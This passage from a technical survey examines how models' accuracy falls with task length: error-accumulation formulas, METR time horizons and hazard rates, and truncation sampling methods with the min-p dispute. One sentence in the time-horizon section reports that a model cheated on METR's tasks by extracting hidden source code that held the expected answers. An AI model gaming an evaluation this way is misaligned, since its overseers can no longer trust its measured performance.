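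In their account, a small total error does no harm, because the network's final calculation still lands near the right token and choosing that token removes the error. The model outputs a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. If the errors at different output tokens were independent, accuracy would follow LeCun's formula, (1 − r)^n, where n is the number of output tokens and r is the error rate per token. Raju and Netrapalli found that this formula fitted their data poorly. Their explanation is that the model applies the same slightly wrong attention throughout an output, so a flaw that affects one token tends to affect the others.

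They therefore consider only the largest error in each output, since the output is correct if even that one stays below the threshold. Let c be the size of the task, such as the number of digits. They assume that the largest error has q independent components, each following a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to c. The accuracy a is then the probability that the combined error is below the threshold:

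$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{x} t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt, \qquad x = \frac{q}{2rc^2}$$

Γ(q/2) is the value of the same integral taken to infinity, so a approaches 1 as x grows. r measures the noise relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). This case shows the general behaviour, in which accuracy stays close to 1 while c is small and then falls quickly as c grows.

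For large tasks x is small, so $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, which comes to about $x^{q/2}/(q/2)$. Substituting for x gives

$$a \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2+1)}\left(\frac{q}{2r}\right)^{q/2} c^{-q}$$

Accuracy on very large tasks therefore falls in proportion to $c^{-q}$. The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix agrees with this derivation. With q = 4, doubling the size of a large task divides accuracy by 16, whereas under the main text's exponent it would divide accuracy by 256.

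Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking on. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, picking the best non-adjacent entries from a list, listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi, multiplying, and three kinds of addition. The Hanoi prompt included a rule that gives every move. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, following the predicted curve, which the researchers take as evidence against a collapse of reasoning.

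The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again.

They also used the theory to design a better prompt. If the model attends to the wrong digits, labelling each digit should help. With their prompt, the model writes each number as a polynomial, so that the hundreds digit is attached to x², then multiplies the polynomials and converts the result back to a number. They tested this by having models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. Based on the fitted values of r and q, Flash's accuracy falls to 50% at about 8 digits with the plain prompt and about 17 with the polynomial one, compared with about 12 for the stronger Pro model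 with the plain prompt. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also breaks the work into smaller steps and includes instructions to check two of them carefully.

The good fit is not strong evidence that attention causes the errors, because all the tests compare accuracy curves and none measures attention inside a model. Another version of the formula fitted about equally well. It treats the contributions from different tokens as independent, so the spread grows only with the square root of c. Raju and Netrapalli rejected this version because its values of q were too large to interpret easily. Their preferred version sometimes gives values that are too small to interpret easily. For Pro on step-by-step addition, q is 0.56, and it is hard to say what half a wrong token would be.

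### Different curves for the same decline

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, measured similar tasks, including addition and shifting every letter in a string to the next one in the alphabet, on GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They too found high accuracy on short outputs followed by a sudden drop, which they call an accuracy cliff. But they fitted it with a different two-parameter formula for an output of N symbols:

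$$P(\text{correct}) = e^{-\beta_0\alpha^{N-1}N}$$

Here β₀ is the error rate for the shortest outputs, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra symbol. Accuracy follows LeCun's exponential if α is 1, but eventually falls much faster if α is even slightly above 1.

The two accounts can give similar predictions in the range where researchers collect most of their data and very different ones beyond it. As an illustration, one column uses Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 4 and r = 0.00025, which is close to the fit for Flash on list reversal. The other two columns use parameters chosen to match that formula at length 70 and, for Hou and colleagues, also at length 40.

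| Length | Constant error rate of 1.03% | Raju and Netrapalli | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 66% | 96% | 96% |
| 70 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | 36% | 19% | 0.003% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.8% | practically 0 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a smaller departure from exponential decay. On puzzles that involve tracking a list as it is rearranged, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time at 10 steps and 34% at 30. A constant error rate that gives 78% at 10 steps would give 47% at 30. The paper instead models the error rate as rising linearly with the number of steps. A rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step comes close to both figures. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps in. Models that could hand the tracking to a program were right 76% to 94% of the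 time, compared with 17% to 42% for those that relied on written reasoning alone.

Whether dividing a long job improves accuracy depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant error rate, five outputs of 20 symbols have the same 36% chance of all being correct as one output of 100. On Hou and colleagues' curve, dividing the job this way raises the chance from almost zero to about 98%, because each new output starts again at the low error rate. They suggest this is why systems that spread a task over several calls do well, although their own experiments used only single outputs. The gain also requires that the job can be divided and that whatever passes from one part to the next is correct.

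## Success rates and task length: do agents fail at a constant rate?

Most real work, such as debugging a program, does not come in equal steps that a researcher can count, as a running sum does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. Agents' success rates fall as this time grows, and researchers have used the shape of the decline to debate whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

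### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each result.

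METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Paid specialists attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times of this kind, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

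$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's human times come from specialists who start with little context, so someone who already knows the project would probably need less time.

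Time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. In June, METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

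In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which models did worse than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

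Horizon estimates also depend on the task suite and the method of analysis. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by about 55%. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the original results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however much of the task it has already done. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom:

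$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The constant-rate model is LeCun's formula with task length measured in human minutes instead of tokens, and it also assumes that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

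Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If it failed at a constant rate with a half-life of 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, and it would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%. The 50% horizon is doubtful, however, because its confidence interval extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

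METR's human testers did not fit the formula either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Ord suggested that people might recover better from mistakes, or that the results might combine testers of different ability.

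### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes over time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1) over the course of a task. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the human testers. He concluded that models do not get worse as errors accumulate, and that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task.

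The results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. A formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, changing κ from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on ten-hour tasks from 25% to 35%, but cuts the 99% horizon from about four minutes to about 15 seconds. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would require a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models, and the discrepancy remained unexplained.

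Hamilton's Weibull formula fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven, so the fits don't establish which is right. The two formulas nearly agree at intermediate success rates, but according to Ord, Hamilton's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as METR's. For work that needs 99% reliability, the choice of formula therefore matters more than most differences between models.

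Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The hazard per human-minute can therefore seem to fall between 2 and 30 minutes because the longer tasks are not much harder for a model.

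### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises the more basic objection that METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks instead of following one task as it gets longer. A fall in the curve therefore combines what happens as an agent works through a task with differences between the tasks.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. On the easy tasks it has a half-life of 16 hours, and on the hard ones a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task.

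| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Two runs both succeed | Two runs both succeed, if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% | 13% |

The hazard appears to fall in the overall success rates because the runs that survive are mostly the easy ones, as in the earlier example of mixed tasks. At a constant hazard, a 73% success rate at one hour would become 53% at two hours and 28% at four, but the overall rates are 58% and 45%.

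Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any METR curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curves could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. Hamilton's low values therefore do not show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

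Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of them.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs help because they hold the task fixed. If the hazard is constant, two independent runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a task twice as long. This is true for both easy and hard tasks, so it is true for any mixture of them. In the table, the agent succeeds in both runs on 45% of two-hour tasks, which is also its single-run success rate on four-hour tasks.

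If all tasks were equally difficult, the same overall curve would mean that the hazard fell during each task. The agent would then succeed twice on only 34% of two-hour tasks. Comparing the single-run curve with the curve for pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, can therefore distinguish explanations that fit the single-run curve equally well.

Zhao turns this into a general test. Let k describe the hazard within each task in the way κ describes it for the whole curve, and let tasks vary in difficulty. Two successes are then as likely as one success on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long:

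$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

If the hazard is constant, 1/k is 1 and the factor is 2. The hazard rises if 1/k is below 1 and falls if 1/k is above 1.

METR's data showed no clear sign of a falling hazard, since no model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. For five leading models on the original suite, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates of 1/k were between 0.24 and 0.43, and every interval was below 0.8. These estimates used only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might fail for a shared technical reason. Opus 4.5 had a 1/k of 0.43, and its 50% horizon on Zhao's fit was 132 minutes for one success and about 98 minutes for two. A constant hazard would have reduced the horizon for two successes to 66 minutes.

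Zhao's estimate of 132 minutes is less than half METR's figure for Opus 4.5 on that suite. In Zhao's fit, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.25 rather than 0.09, so the way the curve was fitted may explain much of the puzzle about this model.

Results on the larger suite were less consistent. Nine of ten leading models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, and three of five did when the pairs came from different batches. But when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts, none of the ten models did. Zhao has not identified the reason.

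Zhao cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría that agrees with the main result. Requiring success on all four attempts made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

### What the data cannot verify

The test assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs tend to succeed or fail together for some other reason, the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. Zhao checked for extra agreement within batches, but in simulations the check detected a correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time.

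The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort that mix. Zhao's estimates also assume that the overall success curve has the same shape as METR's. A version without this assumption gave intervals too wide to be useful.

Even if all this is true, the result shows a rising hazard only if a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data can't be used to test this, because each task has only one length. A k above 1 might mean that errors compound within a task, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent from the start.

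Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths and sometimes inserting errors, as the running-sum experiments did. Accuracy in those experiments fell from turn to turn, which supports a rising hazard on artificial tasks. For METR's software tasks, the evidence counts against inferring a falling hazard from the curve, but it is too weak to establish a rising one.

### How much a lower error rate helps

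The shape of the hazard curve affects how much a constraint can achieve. In the Forethought version of the half-life essay, Ord writes that lowering the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve's shape. This is correct if the hazard is constant within each task. If a constraint halved the hazard on both the easy and the hard tasks in the table, the agent would do as well on four-hour tasks as it previously did on two-hour ones.

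Halving the hazard does not generally double the horizon if the hazard changes over the course of a task. When all tasks are alike and success follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, halving the hazard multiplies the horizon at every success rate by $2^{1/\kappa}$. The horizon more than triples if κ is 0.6, but grows by only 41% if κ is 2. A constraint that halves the step error rate could therefore increase the length of task an agent can manage by much more or much less than a factor of two.

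In Zhao's model, halving the hazard on every task multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/k}$. The same factor relates pass^2 to single-run success, so repeated runs also give an estimate of the benefit. For Opus 4.5, the horizon would lengthen by about 35%. This estimate needs Zhao's assumptions, except the one that a long task behaves like a short one that continues.

It also assumes that the constraint helps equally on every task, which is unlikely if the constraint only prevents occasional slips. GPT-5 failed all six runs on a third of the two-hour tasks, where such a constraint would do little, and always succeeded on another third, where it needs no help. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the rest, removing every slip would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 67%. To improve further, it would need to solve tasks it always failed, where the cause is more likely to be a repeated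 mistake or a missing ability than an unlucky sample.

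## Removing improbable tokens: top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

Errors that come from sampling an unlikely token are the easiest to prevent, because software can remove unlikely tokens before sampling. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all make no sense at a given point. If each of these has a probability of one in five million, their combined probability is about 1%. If any one of them would spoil the output, the chance of avoiding them all for 1,000 tokens is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Reducing their combined probability to 0.01% would raise that chance to about 90%.

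A lower temperature shrinks this tail of improbable tokens but never removes it. Truncation removes it by setting the probability of some tokens to zero before the draw and rescaling the rest. If A is the set of tokens that stay in, the new probabilities are

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A} p(u)} \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The methods differ in how they choose A, which they do again for every token.

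### Rules for choosing the cut-off

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Using the same k in every context suits few of them well. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", which has only one sensible continuation, with "The story begins with", which has a great many.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, lets the number vary. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable, $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and keeps the first j of them, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

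$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} p(v_i) \ge p$$

Locally typical sampling starts from a theory about human language. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, hypothesise that text seems natural when each word is about as surprising as a reader would expect at that point. The surprise of a token is −ln p(v), and its average over the distribution is the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v). The method sorts tokens by the distance between the two,

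$$d(v) = \left|-\ln p(v) - H\right|$$

and keeps those with the smallest distances until their probabilities add up to at least p. This can exclude the most probable token. Meister and colleagues compare it to 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would be astonished.

Entropy can also set a minimum probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, proposed eta sampling, which keeps every token with a probability above

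$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-H}\right)$$

The term $e^{-H}$ is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009, the minimum probability stays at 0.0009 until the distribution is as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens, then falls to let more tokens through.

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, compares each token with the most probable one:

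$$A = \{v : p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_u p(u)\}$$

The table applies these rules to a peaked distribution (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and a flat one (0.25, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10).

| Rule | Tokens kept, peaked | Tokens kept, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 1 | 5 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.85 | 1 | 5 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5 | 6 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 1 | 6 |

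Top-k keeps a token with a probability of 0.03 in the peaked case and discards one with 0.15 in the flat case. Min-p requires a probability of at least 0.09 in the peaked case and 0.025 in the flat case. Nucleus and locally typical sampling keep the same tokens here, but if p were 0.5, nucleus sampling would keep the three most probable tokens in the flat distribution, while locally typical sampling would keep the second, third and fourth most probable.

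Small changes in a setting can determine whether a particular error is possible. In the Lisbon example, where "12", "21" and "2" had probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, min-p at 0.1 keeps only "12". Min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, both common settings, also keep "21", and rescaling raises its probability slightly, from 7% to 7.2%.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that the result also depends on whether the software applies temperature before or after truncation. Suppose the temperature is 2. If min-p at 0.1 comes first, only "12" is left and the temperature has no effect. If the temperature comes first, it lowers the probability of "12" to 0.68, so the minimum is 0.068 and all three dates remain. In general, applying min-p after a temperature of T is equivalent to applying it before with $p_{\text{base}}$ raised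 to the power T. At a temperature of 2, a setting of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.01, and at a temperature of 3 it acts like 0.001.

Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature because temperature doesn't change their order. So does top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose scores are within n standard deviations of the highest score. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule that temperature doesn't affect, which sorts the tokens by score and cuts the list where the scores drop sharply.

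### What a threshold can guarantee

Hewitt and colleagues explain the tail as a side effect of training. The loss for a word that appears in the training text is −ln p, which goes to infinity as p approaches zero. A model therefore protects itself by giving every word some probability, even where the word could not occur. They describe the result as a mixture,

$$p = \lambda\,p^* + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

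where p* is the true distribution of the language, q is close to uniform, and λ is close to 1. Truncation tries to undo the smoothing by recovering the words that have some probability under p*.

A much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four illustrates the harm. Its text makes sense locally without smoothing, but uniform smoothing lets it draw a word that never followed the previous four in training. Once it does, it has no useful statistics for the next word either, and the text turns to nonsense.

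The mixture also suggests that the threshold should be low. If smoothing accounts for 20% of the probability and spreads it evenly over 50,000 words, an impossible word gets a probability of only 0.000004. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 can discard words with a probability of nearly 0.05, over 10,000 times as much. GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so nucleus sampling at 0.95 removed the surname of every other Donald. Eta sampling keeps those surnames, and human raters found the long documents it produced more plausible. However, the mixture is an idealisation, and Hewitt and colleagues say its most tenuous part is their assumption that flatter distributions contain less smoothing.

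Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved when a threshold is certain to work. Suppose the model never gives a token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. If token i is impossible, the true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves token i with at most

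$$1 - e^{-\delta}$$

A sampler that keeps only tokens above this value therefore never picks one whose true probability is zero.

This condition is hard to meet. If the model underestimates the probability of some tokens by up to 10%, the threshold has to be 0.1, which would discard almost every token in a context where hundreds of words are possible. For a threshold of 0.0009 to be safe, the model must never underestimate any token's probability by more than 0.09%. Nobody can check this for real text, because the true probabilities are unknown.

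Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds also discard good tokens, and tested an alternative. A network condenses the context into a few thousand numbers and computes scores for the whole vocabulary from them, so there are many distributions it can't represent. Their method uses this limitation to work out which tokens must have some true probability. It can reject a fairly probable token and keep a less probable one, which no threshold can do. In pilot tests it did better than threshold methods, but only when sampling was close to greedy.

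Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not make a token correct. The true distribution describes what people write, and Finlayson and colleagues use internet text as a stand-in for it. People write false statements and copy dates wrongly, so "21" has a true probability above zero even when the traveller asked for the 12th. Aboulalaâ observes that ungrammatical sentences also have a small but nonzero true probability. If so, very few tokens are impossible, and a practical threshold has to discard tokens that are possible but rare.

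### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text, especially at high temperatures. Their main tests used Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These are the percentages of correct answers with nucleus sampling and min-p:

| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
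|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The differences at high temperatures are large, but they are of limited use because min-p's accuracy is still low there. On GPQA at temperatures of 2 and 3, min-p kept the model producing answers, but they were hardly better than guesses, which would score 25% because each question has four options. On GSM8K, min-p at 1.5 did far better than nucleus sampling at 1.5, but only about half as well as either method at 0.7.

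Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories written by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and 54 of 70 responses passed their checks. The first version of the paper reported that min-p scored higher than nucleus sampling in all settings.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (June 2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalysed the evidence in the min-p paper and found that the paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain sampling without truncation. They then ran 12 tests comparing min-p with plain and nucleus sampling at three temperatures, using the settings meant to produce varied stories. Min-p was significantly better in five tests. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better in one, which compared its quality with that of plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

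The original analysis instead pooled all the settings into a single test. One setting was nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which nearly always leaves only one token, and its low scores pulled down the average for nucleus sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues also read the raters' written comments and found that more raters preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

For the benchmarks, they tested nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p. Testing a method in more configurations can raise its best score, so they compared the methods' best scores over equal numbers of configurations. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better than the other methods on two models, but the overall result did not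 change.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper and withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p. They also ran a second human study with longer reading times, complete stories and a more sensible low-diversity setting for nucleus sampling. They say this study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

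The two sides are partly answering different questions. Min-p helps someone who has to use a temperature of 2, but someone who wants few errors can choose a lower temperature, where the reanalysis found no clear advantage for min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues say more research is needed to establish that all samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning.

### Temperature and accuracy at ordinary settings

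La Rosa tested whether truncation helps at the temperatures people use in practice. The experiment used thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, with questions from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. La Rosa also ran ten of the models with several truncation rules.

Without truncation, six of 13 models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. An AI model labelled a sample of the outputs without being given the temperature. It classed every sampled Llama-3.1-8B output that hit the length limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text.

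The tail argument predicts this derailment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of outputs that hit the limit rose by 75 percentage points. If every token were equally likely to start a collapse, a 0.35% chance per token would be enough to derail 75% of 400-token answers. The three models that La Rosa tested at higher temperatures also collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro, where answers are about twice as long as on GSM8K.

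Truncation prevented most of the damage at temperature 1.3. Every truncation rule improved the accuracy of the fragile models that La Rosa tested with them, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. But on the six robust models in this comparison, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although a gain of up to 9 points is consistent with the data. At 1.0, truncation helped only Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the only model that had already lost accuracy at that temperature.

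Post-training seems to affect how fragile a model is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but had different post-training, and Hermes lost half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro as Llama did. Developers can check for fragility without an answer key by counting how many more outputs hit the length limit when they raise the temperature.

These results come from 50 questions per test, and the main MMLU-Pro questions were all about business. The models answered without extended thinking. When La Rosa turned thinking on for Qwen3-8B, one of the robust models, that model lost 10 points on a set of 25 questions, so thinking models may behave differently. The tests ended after a single answer, whereas an agent might write hundreds of messages, each of which could derail.

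Some open models come with a temperature below 1.0, the default in the main commercial interfaces. La Rosa found in July 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came set to 0.6, and that Mistral recommended 0.15 for some models. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, defaults to a temperature of 0.8 together with top-k at 40, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05. Developers of open models often recommend a combination too. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used one such combination for a small Qwen3 model, with a temperature of 0.6, nucleus sampling at 0.95 and top-k at 20.

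For closed models, Aboulalaâ writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use nucleus sampling by default in their chat systems, but gives no source.

### Errors that truncation leaves or adds

Truncation cannot correct a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability. In La Rosa's tests, three of the fragile models were about as accurate at temperature 1.3 as under greedy decoding, counting only the answers they finished. They would probably have made their remaining errors anyway. The running-sum models also made errors at temperature 0.

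Truncation can also make a confident mistake certain. Suppose the traveller's "12/11" leads the model to give 11 December a probability of 0.90 and the correct date, 12 November, a probability of 0.08. Without truncation, ten independent attempts have a 57% chance of producing the correct date at least once. With min-p at 0.1, the correct date falls below the minimum of 0.09, so the model can never produce it from that context. This matters for any system that generates several attempts and picks the best.

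Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling become greedy decoding when k is 1, p is close to zero and $p_{\text{base}}$ is 1, respectively. The model may then get stuck in a loop, because each repetition in the context makes the next more likely. Finlayson and colleagues say that modern models suffer less from this, and Meister and colleagues note that random sampling can end in loops too. Strict truncation also makes separate attempts more alike. When Nguyen and colleagues generated sets of three stories using nucleus sampling at p = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, raters gave the sets an average of 2.4 out of 10 for diversity.

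Relaxing the decoding settings does not necessarily stop outputs from running too long. *What Does a Harness Repair?* compared greedy decoding with the recommended sampling settings for two small models. The share of answers that hit the token limit changed by at most 2.3 percentage points in 10 of the 12 comparisons and rose by nearly 10 points in the other two.

All these rules also select tokens without accounting for what could follow them. Suppose the first token of an output is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete output has probability 0.06. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that complete output has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 removes B, even though the most probable output starts with B.

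A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling, which reduces the chance of B to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of complete outputs instead raises it to 82%, but there are far too many possible outputs to compare. Beam search, an older method, approximates the most probable output by extending a fixed number of partial outputs and keeping the best. According to Aboulalaâ, it works well for translation and speech recognition but produces short, bland or repetitive text in open-ended writing.

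The most probable output may not be good, either. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments by Stahlberg and Byrne in which the most probable translation was usually an empty string.

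## Forcing output to follow a grammar or schema

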